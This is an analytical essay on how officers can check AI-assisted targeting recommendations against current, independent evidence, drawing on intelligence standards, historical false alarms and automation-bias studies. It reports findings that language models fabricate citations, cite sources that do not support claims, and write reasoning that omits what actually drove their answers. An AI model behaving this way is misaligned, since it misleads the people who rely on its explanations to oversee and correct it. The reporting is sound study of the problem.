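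The standard endnote also has no field for a software version. According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed a standard in December 2024 on citing open-source and commercial data, including services that use AI. Pangea Research notes that the new standard, unlike the older directives, covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool. However, it applies only to public and commercial information, and much of the evidence behind a target is neither public nor commercial.

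### Keeping evidence apart from judgement

The companion rule, Directive 203, covers analysts' reasoning. ODNI published it as *Analytic Standards* (2015), and the Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts have to distinguish what the intelligence shows from what they assume and what they conclude. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

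In the invented case, the link between the calls and the enemy commander depends on the assumption that he still carries the phone. If he gave it to his brother last month, the calls are not evidence of a command post. The target entry should include this assumption because the officer might be able to check it with one phone call. Under Directive 203, analysts should also give plausible alternatives, such as that the building is a truck repair garage.

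Analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood refers to the event or fact, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgement. In the standard vocabulary, "very likely" means 80–95%, so an analyst who agreed with the software's figure of 0.91 would write that the building is very likely a command post. She might then add, in a separate sentence, that she has low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one phone, whose location has a 300-metre margin of error. The software shows only the 0.91, so the officer cannot tell whether the evidence behind it is weak or strong.

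### Labels on machine-made intelligence

In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) began labeling products made by machines. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a border around each one with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Software fills in the matrix for each product. Whitworth wanted commanders to know what they were looking at so that they could "possibly ask additional questions".

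An officer who sees from the label that no analyst has looked at the image has a good reason to ask one to do so. But the label doesn't show whether the machine was right, and, based on the public description, it may not lead her to the image. NGA declined to release the template or the full wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the label includes the model's version or error rate.

People could not check every detection at NGA's scale. In May 2025, Whitworth spoke of millions of machine detections a day (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). At five seconds each, checking one million would take about 1,400 hours, or more than 170 eight-hour shifts. NGA has therefore begun to approve models as well as individual outputs. It set criteria for a "model card", a document that describes a model, and had accredited two models by the time of the speech. An officer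 can learn from accreditation that a model usually recognises trucks, but she still has to look at the picture to find out whether two particular trucks are water tankers.

NGA has since announced further steps but has given little public detail. ExecutiveGov mentions new AI standards that followed the labels. Whitworth's successor promised a wider plan that would include "maturing AI governance", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

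### When a language model writes the explanation

Military Times describes Maven as using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. A paragraph from such a model is part of the evidence trail, even when it looks like a summary of it. The system should store the paragraph as it stores the rest of the trail, along with the model's version, the prompt, the documents the model received and any edits people made.

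Suppose the officer in the invented case reads, "Intercepts confirm that the building serves as a command post (report 2217)." She would want to know whether report 2217 exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the model based the sentence on it. Researchers have measured all three in civilian systems. Most of the tests used web pages or encyclopedia questions, so failure rates may be different with a military database, but the same kinds of failure probably occur.

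**Whether the source exists.** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited when answering 100 research questions. Addresses that did not work were looked up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed, and 3% to 13% were also missing from the archive, so they had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may have been real pages. Agents that search in many steps and write long reports invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search.

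This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because software can look up an identifier in a fraction of a second. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking addresses, confirmed failures fell below 1%. But a smaller model with the same tool kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. A military system could avoid relying on the model by displaying only citations that are in the database.

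**Whether the source supports the claim.** A citation can link to a working, relevant page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 14 language models research 130 questions and write reports with citations. Another language model then judged whether each cited page supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Even at 77%, a summary with ten citations would contain two or three that do not support the text.

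Longer searches made this worse. As the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all the links still worked, and the pages were on topic. An officer who judged a summary by how many relevant sources it cited would therefore notice nothing wrong.

The method probably overcounts failures somewhat. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. It also counts a claim as unsupported when the judging model's verdict is uncertain. The researchers checked only 50 to 100 of that model's judgements by hand. Newer models may do better. But even if the method itself produced half of the apparent failures, the officer would still have to open the sources, and ten of them at 40 seconds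 each would take her almost seven minutes.

A summary can also cite sources accurately but leave out other evidence. *DeepTRACE* (2025) scores citation accuracy and completeness separately. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7. The available sources support the answer's statements in ten places, so the answer cites only 4/10 of the possible support. An officer checking a recommended target would also want a count of the sources that contradict the claim.

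When a model revises a text, it can remove the links between claims and their sources. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports that when one research agent revised its drafts after criticizing them itself, 68% of the new versions had no citations. Another agent lost an average of 11 citations and seven supported claims in revision. If a staff officer asks a model to shorten a target summary, the software should keep the original and compare its citations with those in the shorter version.

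**Whether the source produced the claim.** A model may answer from its training data and then cite a document that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) would count that citation as correct but not faithful, because faithfulness requires that the model's internal computation used the cited document to construct the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared a base model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful. The extra training did not make citations more faithful, and one agent did slightly worse than the base model.

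Whether the model used the sources it cites matters when the evidence changes. If report 2217 really does show a command post, the officer can rely on the report, however the model reached its recommendation. But suppose the model recommended the strike because of the trucks and then cited the calls. When the analyst discovers that the trucks are water tankers, the case for the strike no longer holds. Because the written explanation never mentioned the trucks, nobody reading it would know that the recommendation needed another look.

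Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be misleading in the same way. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to a wider range of models that anyone can download and run, to see whether the low rates were peculiar to those two.

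*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that the test measures faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that a model may also mention a hint that did not influence its answer. The paper's experiments used fairly small models, so they do not show that the larger ones were faithful. The dispute changes little for an officer, because she cannot use the written reasoning as proof of what the recommendation depends on if it might omit the real reason.

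An analyst can easily put a hint in a military prompt, for example by typing, "We think this is a command post. Please assess." The model agrees and cites the three calls. The officer then counts the analyst and the model as two opinions, although the model may only be repeating the analyst's. The stored prompt would show her the analyst's remark. She could also have someone rerun the question without the remark, or without the calls, to see whether the answer changes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* cautions that nobody can establish faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone, so a rerun would give her a clue rather than proof.

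### The false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two older cases show what a successful trace looks like under extreme pressure. Both took place at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reviewed them for the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980, and the government's auditors, the General Accounting Office, followed in 1981 with *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*

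On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre, its backup site and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Officers began a threat assessment conference, a call in which staff at the command centres compare information. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Meanwhile, NORAD staff contacted the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a launch. After about six minutes they knew that the alarm was false. It was caused by data from a test scenario that had got into the live warning computer.

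The four command centres agreed with each other because all four screens showed the output of the same computer. Anyone who had treated them as independent sources would have counted one source four times. Tracing the screens back to the computer would not have revealed the error either, because the computer did contain data showing an attack. The staff also had to check the sensors, which the test data had not affected.

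The alarm of 3 June 1980 started at about 2:26 in the morning, Washington time, when Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The duty staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Bomber crews had already started their engines. The officers on duty again held a conference, checked the sensors and concluded that there was no attack. The fault returned three days later.

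The cause was a failed computer chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other centres. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip sometimes put a 2 where a zero belonged. This time a call to NORAD was enough to cast serious doubt on the alarm, because the error occurred after the data left NORAD's computer. The disagreement between the screens was another clue that the staff did not have in November.

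NORAD's staff had big advantages over the officer in the invented strike. They could contact the sensor stations at once, and they had satellites and radars that worked in different ways. They also needed to know whether something was happening at that moment, which they could check with a working sensor. Even so, aircraft had taken off or started their engines before anyone was sure.

### The school in Minab

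On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separating them was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. The school had a website and was active on social media.

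The best account so far of what went wrong comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed on preliminary findings. They told CNN that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had not updated it to show the school. If that is right, an officer could have traced the target to its source without finding a discrepancy. The coordinates would have matched the target file, and the file would have matched the agency's entry for a military site, but that entry would have been about ten or more years out of date.

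This account is still unconfirmed. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request days earlier. In late March they were still waiting for an official explanation, and no official finding on the cause appears to have become public since.

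Outsiders know even less about AI's part in the strike. Nobody has shown publicly that software picked out the school. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for giving Maven outdated data. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary by researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), also attributes the strike to what appears to be faulty historical data. It adds that AI-enabled tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking, modelling or choosing weapons for the target. That is an informed guess based on how widely US forces use such tools. Maven may have ranked the site, drafted a justification for striking it, or done neither.

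The distinction between human and machine error may also matter less here than it seems. If an agency supplied an old entry, a person failed to update it. But software that ranked the entry without checking its date against newer images would have passed the mistake on faster, in a list so long that people were less likely to check the entry again. RUSI suggests that cuts to the offices that work on civilian harm probably made things worse. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had cut CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

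### Evidence that is current and independent

NORAD's staff succeeded because they found current evidence that did not come from the record in question. In Minab, according to CNN's account, a trace to the database would have reached evidence that was neither current nor independent. An officer therefore has to trace a recommendation to evidence that is both current and independent of the record they are checking.

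How recent the evidence must be depends on how quickly the facts can change. A truck can leave within a minute, so an hour-old image is weak evidence of where it is now. A building usually keeps its purpose for years, but an image from before 2013 was far too old to rely on at Minab. An officer can test whether evidence is independent of the record by asking whether the evidence would look different if the record were wrong.

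| Record to check | Evidence that would repeat the mistake | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile attack on NORAD's screens, November 1979 | The screens at the other command centres | Radars and satellites |
| Military site in Minab | A copy of the database entry, or a model's summary of it | A recent image, or the school's website |
| Two military trucks in a yard | The fused record that includes the labels | The drone video |
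| No protected site near a target | A second list drawn from the same database | Recent photographs, or reports from aid workers |

No-strike lists, which name places such as hospitals and schools that forces should not attack, need the same test. Checking a target against one can seem like an independent safeguard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, has automated the check. The software looks for civilian sites within a circle around the proposed target. It always uses the US military's global No Strike List, and the user chooses any other datasets, the size of the circle and the number of checks.

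The magazine notes that the No Strike List can be out of date. If nobody has added a new school, the search finds nothing, and an officer could mistake the empty result for proof that no civilians are nearby. The search also misses listed sites outside its radius, so a 50-metre search around a military building won't find a school 90 metres away. The result should therefore show the search radius and when the entries for that area were last updated.

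Palantir proposes to add newer information, such as the locations of mobile phones, social media posts and photographs from aid groups. Much of this is unstructured text, pictures and video, which staff could hardly search by hand at the pace of a campaign. The company's AI tools can scan it for signs of civilians, and a targeting officer then confirms or rejects each finding. Such sources are less reliable than a good database, and an enemy could plant false posts to protect a real headquarters. But they can reveal a school that opened after the database was last updated, and the officer can then order a new image before deciding.

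Getting a new image also takes time. Whitworth said that in recent exercises a simpler interface had cut the time to write a request for satellite imagery from 60 minutes to five. That does not include the wait for a satellite to pass overhead, which planners can allow for when the target is fixed. Writing the request would take almost half of the officer's 12 minutes, so she would do better to ask the drone crew to turn the camera back to the yard.

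## Checking the evidence under time pressure

Turning the drone's camera back to the yard helps only if the officer then looks at the picture. In accounts from Gaza, American targeting units and a US warship in 1988, people had evidence available but used little of it. Experiments with pilots, pathologists and members of the public help explain why, and some have tested displays that could make checking quicker.

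### Twenty seconds per target

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of hurried checks during the war in Gaza, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in it. They described Lavender as a program that rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

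In earlier wars, an officer who wanted approval to kill someone in his home had to cross-check evidence that the target was a senior operative, find his address and establish when he was home. This was slow, but the list of targets held only a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army added junior members to it. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them correct. From then on, officers could adopt its selections without looking at the intelligence behind them.

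For alleged junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was male, because the military wings have no women. An officer could check this by, for instance, listening to the target's voice. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A review of the likely collateral damage followed the identity check.

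B.'s check could catch a woman the program marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. He said a common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Because the voice was male, the wrong person passed the check. An analyst who listened for longer might have noticed that the speaker was not the man in the file.

The 90% figure may also have stopped being true. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the rating needed to make someone a target, and at times the program began to select police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold lets in weaker cases, so the error rate probably rose above the 10% found in the sample. Checking whether the targets were male would not have revealed such an increase.

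One source defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. An army could have found the time, however. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 people comes to about 6,200 hours, or 26 analysts working eight hours a day for a month. If 10% of the names were wrong and the check caught them all, that is 100 minutes of work for each person wrongly marked. Ten minutes may be too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, so the real figures could be several times higher.

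The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the account and describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence (IDF, 2024). Under IDF procedures, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack. An operational commander then decides whether to strike.

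This disagreement may partly reflect a difference between rules and practice, since officers under pressure can skip an examination that a written procedure requires. But the sources also said that the army had authorised them to skip it, which contradicts the IDF's account. The two sides also disagree about the software. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that the tool is Lavender or shares its technology.

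This supports the sources on what the software does, but not on how long anyone spent checking its output. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that a parallel report in the Guardian used the same six sources, so that report does not add independent confirmation. Logs of which files officers opened, and for how long, could settle how long the checks took, but none appear to be public.

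### "Accept, accept, accept"

The American artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had a different job from B. He was confirming potential targets as Maven put them on his screen, and a commander would still have had to approve any strike. Quick acceptance can be sensible when the picture plainly shows a tank, but the next reviewer would see that a person had accepted the item and might assume he had checked it.

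Maven's early users had the opposite habit. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Manson told Tech Policy Press that its labels flickered on and off because the model assessed each video frame separately. A contractor persuaded the operators to try again, and during a live raid the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no one watching had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections at that stage were wrong.

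A success like that gives people a good reason to pay attention to the software, but they can't use it to identify which of the next hundred detections is wrong. The operators in Somalia also learned of errors quickly because they were watching the same scene the model was analyzing. A targeter who accepts an item and passes it on may never find out whether it was right, so he has little chance to adjust how much he relies on the system.

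People also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Manson counted six points in the targeting process where a person had been involved, based on her reporting in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, computers were taking over at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. The people who remain cannot assume that a colleague has already examined the evidence.

They also cannot assume that early experience will hold for the rest of a crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions without human help. The average value on a scale of simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models were general-purpose versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and military systems may behave differently. If the pattern did carry over, recommendations would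 become more dangerous just as staff had grown tired and used to accepting them.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner, which had just left Bandar Abbas, for a fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation and compared the crew's statements with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing, but in the last minutes before the captain fired, crew members had reported that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker might.

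The correct altitude was shown in the same room, as a number on small screens away from the large tactical displays. The system did not show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so an operator had to read the number, wait and read it again to find out. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to engage, and for much of that time he was also directing a gun battle.

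The crew believed one another's reports over correct data from the machine, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what they saw. A person in that state needs a display that can be understood at a glance. An upward arrow beside the altitude would have taken about a second to read.

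### Experiments on time pressure

Experiments can vary time pressure alone, but field accounts cannot isolate its effect because fear, orders and workload change along with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had 28 participants assess pathology cases with an AI's advice, sometimes under time pressure. The paper measured how far each person moved from a first judgement towards the AI's. On the usual version of this measure, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

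Time pressure had a real but modest effect. A pathologist who first estimated the share of tumour cells at 30% and then saw the AI suggest 50% would settle on about 40% with plenty of time and 41% in a hurry. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI also tended to rely on it more. An officer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has checked enough, because it may come from the AI's answer.

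In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of 28 participants trained in pathology. The AI improved their overall performance, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first judgement at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the errors larger.

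Psychologists have linked time pressure to greater reliance often enough that researchers use the link to check new measures of reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI and tests it on 40 people building web applications, half with one hour and half with four. The paper cites seven earlier studies to argue that a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, add that time pressure changes which kind of help is useful. In their experiment with logic puzzles, people who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the kinds of help differently from those who did not.

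A hurried operator who relies more on the software will do better on average if it is right more often than she is. But her value as a safeguard depends on how she does when the software is wrong, and most of the evidence on those cases comes from older research.

### Experiments on approval and imperfect advice

An approval requirement can fail even when trained people know that they must consent. *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents and could accept or refuse a series of instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a hidden conflict, either between the goals in an instruction or between the instruction and what the aircraft's automation would do with it. The pilots had the authority to refuse and the skill to fly the aircraft, but they often missed the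 conflict and accepted without working out the consequences, especially under time pressure.

Pilots have also acted on a false alarm that their other instruments contradicted. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator, where an automated message wrongly reported an engine fire. All the pilots who faced the message shut down the engine. Some later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. An officer who tells an investigator that she checked the video may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

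Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied a task closer to targeting in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some software only organised the information, while other software recommended a choice. When the software was right, participants decided faster than they did without it. When it was wrong, software that recommended a choice reduced accuracy more than software that organised information, but only if the software was usually reliable. When less reliable software was wrong, both kinds reduced accuracy.

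This result suggests that a good record makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch. It also supports the paper's recommendation that designers give users tools to inspect the raw data where correct decisions cannot be guaranteed. *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004) had reached a similar view from earlier experiments and accidents. It advised against high levels of automation for military command and air traffic control, because conditions there change quickly and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

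How much people know about AI may affect how likely they are to over-rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants could revise their answer after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more likely to over-rely on AI than no course would, although the experiment did not test courses.

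The participants in the nine-country study were ordinary adults, not soldiers. The pilots and pathologists were trained for the kind of work they did in the experiments, but they faced no enemy. Olson and Sarter's pilots are probably the best guide to how an officer would approve an AI's recommendation, since they were skilled people who had limited time to consent to a machine's next action.

### What a check costs the person doing it

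In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat automation bias as a choice. A person weighs the effort of working on a task against the effort and likely result of accepting the machine's answer. She will read an explanation if doing so offers a better balance of effort and likely result than either accepting the answer or doing the task herself.

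Five studies tested this idea with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the AI gave no explanation, people accepted more of its wrong answers in hard mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the proposed route reduced this overreliance in hard mazes, because people could follow the line and see whether it ran through a wall. It helped little in easy mazes, where people could find the way themselves. Explanations that took more effort to understand were less effective. Participants also relied less on the AI when a correct answer earned them more money.

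Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), use the same point to explain why so many experiments find no benefit from explanations. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. The highlighted route does this, but a paragraph explaining why a building is probably a command post usually does not, because the officer still has to find out whether the paragraph is true.

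A recent experiment on written explanations fits this account. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's prediction shown alone with the same prediction accompanied by language-model explanations in different styles. The style changed how much people relied on the AI, but not how accurate their decisions were. People relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was clearest in the group that saw no explanation. The most persuasive style also produced the slowest responses. Timing began only after the last word had appeared, so the total delay was longer than the recorded response times.

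The time it takes to find an error also depends on how common errors are. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an officer whose ten-minute checks catch every error spends an average of 100 minutes for each one she finds. If only one in a hundred is wrong, she spends 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. She may go days without finding an error and conclude that checking is pointless, although a wrong strike would be just as deadly. Cutting the check to one minute brings the average back to 100 minutes per error.

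Pressure from superiors also affects how carefully officers check the evidence. B. told +972 Magazine that his commanders constantly pressed for more targets and "really shouted at us". An officer who gets shouted at for producing too few targets has a strong reason to accept a recommendation, whatever her screen shows. A force that wants officers to check the evidence has to count the time this takes as part of the job, and give them credit for finding errors as well as for approving targets.

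### Confidence scores

A score is the quickest aid to read, taking a second or two. Its value depends on whether the officer can use it to decide where to look. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a score of this kind in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty flight instructors flew simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response to the ice.

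Telling operators an aid's true overall error rate can also help. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 participants a simulated aid for telling friend from foe. They told half the participants how reliable the aid was, and that half matched their reliance to its reliability better than the others did.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people guessing strangers' incomes trusted the AI more sensibly when they saw its confidence score, but the score alone did not make their final decisions more accurate. A person who sees a low score still needs some knowledge of her own to decide better. The instructors had that knowledge because they could feel how the aircraft handled, but an officer with a score of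 0.91 and no video has nothing comparable. She is better off without the score if it is badly calibrated, as it was for the Air Force model that reported 90% confidence but was right 25% of the time.

### Source images beside the claim

A display that puts the original picture next to the label makes it easier to check whether an object is a truck, as the highlighted route made it easier to check the maze. The officer can see the object and reject the label if it is wrong. The software has to take her straight to the relevant seconds of video, and it must not cover the evidence. Maven's early developers had to choose between drawing a box around a detected person and covering him with a coloured blob, which might have hidden a weapon on his shoulder.

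Where the evidence appears affects how long it takes to check, and an officer with 65 seconds to check it can spend little of that time looking for it. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared two ways of showing people a set of possible targets. One used augmented reality to let them see targets through obstacles around them, and the other put every target on a small flat map. People took longer with augmented reality, partly because they first had to look around for the targets. When the researchers removed that search time, they found no significant difference between the displays for people working without AI advice.

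The same result is a reason to be cautious with screen logs. A log can show that an officer had the evidence open for 40 seconds, but not how much of that time she spent judging it.

When no single image can settle a claim, a display can show the conditions on which the recommendation depends. In the invented strike, one such condition is that the commander still carries the phone. Rovira and colleagues (2014) tested this kind of display in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation in Rapid Retasking of ISR Assets*. Their 17 participants redirected surveillance aircraft using software that was right 80% of the time. Showing them the mission factors behind the advice reduced some of the harm when the advice was wrong.

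### Contrary evidence

An officer who is shown three supporting reports before one that contradicts them may make up her mind or run out of time before she reaches the last. Showing the contradicting report first adds no reading if she was going to read all four. It saves time if that report, such as an image of children entering the building, is enough to justify a refusal by itself.

The best evidence for this idea comes from naval personnel, although it concerns layout more than order. Cook and Smallman (2008), in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, gave 27 trainee naval analysts and reservists balanced sets of evidence, in which some items supported a hypothesis and others conflicted with it. The participants tended to select the supporting items. A graphical layout that showed all the evidence at once reduced this tendency compared with plain text, but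 seeing how other analysts had rated the evidence did not.

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy funded years of research on decisions under stress. One product was a display that listed the evidence for and against each explanation of an approaching aircraft, along with the assumptions each explanation required. *Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998) describes tests in which experienced naval officers kept better track of important contacts when they used a system that included this display. The system also had several other aids, including a history of each aircraft's movements, so the tests do not isolate the effect of showing contrary evidence.

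If software chooses this evidence, an empty box can falsely reassure an officer, just as a no-strike search that finds nothing can. The display should therefore list the sources that the software searched.

### Warnings about old data

An operator can read a record's date in a second, and at Minab the date might have prompted someone to order a new image. Dates are easy to overlook when every entry has one, so the software could warn operators only when a record passes a set age, perhaps ten minutes for a truck and a few months for a building.

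A warning should also appear when a value has changed for a technical reason. Manson told Tech Policy Press that in 2001, the battery ran out in a device American forces in Afghanistan were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own position, and the strike hit the Americans. The coordinates on the screen were up to date, but a message that they had reset would have shown the operator that the enemy's coordinates had to be entered again.

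People tend to ignore warnings when there are too many. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of studies of computerised prescribing, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, since the alerts often did not apply to the patient. If a targeting system put a red banner on 900 of 1,000 daily recommendations, and each banner took five seconds to dismiss, dismissing them would take staff 75 minutes a day, and staff would probably stop reading them.

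### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer can form her own view first if the software withholds its answer until she has recorded one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two similar ones on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. The second design made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than ordinary explanations did. People disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

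Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a five-second rule that puts a pause after the AI's recommendation. An officer who has already read "command post, 0.91" may spend the pause looking for reasons to agree. These experiments support putting the pause earlier, while she looks at the evidence and the recommendation is still hidden.

Having operators judge the evidence before they see the AI's recommendation may add less time than expected. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and some had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's. They took no longer than the others, perhaps because they had to look at the X-ray anyway. But they agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In targeting, operators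 who judge first could therefore refuse more justified strikes, which a force might accept when the target is a building but not when it is a missile launcher about to fire.

Judging a case before seeing the software's answer is more practical for a radiologist, who can read an X-ray without help, than for an officer, who can't search a whole city to see whether she would have picked the same building. The officer could still look at the drone clip and the call transcripts and write down what she thinks the building is before the software shows its classification.

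### The 12-minute check with better displays

In the hypothetical strike on the two-storey building, the full check took 50 minutes, but the officer had only 12. The times in the right-hand half of this table are also invented, but they illustrate how much time the displays could save.

| Evidence | Check without the display | Check with it | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two truck labels | 40 minutes of video | 40 seconds, for a 20-second clip beside each label | Anything the model did not label |
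| Phone location | Five-minute call to the signals unit | Five seconds, for a 300-metre circle on the map | An error in the unit's own estimate |
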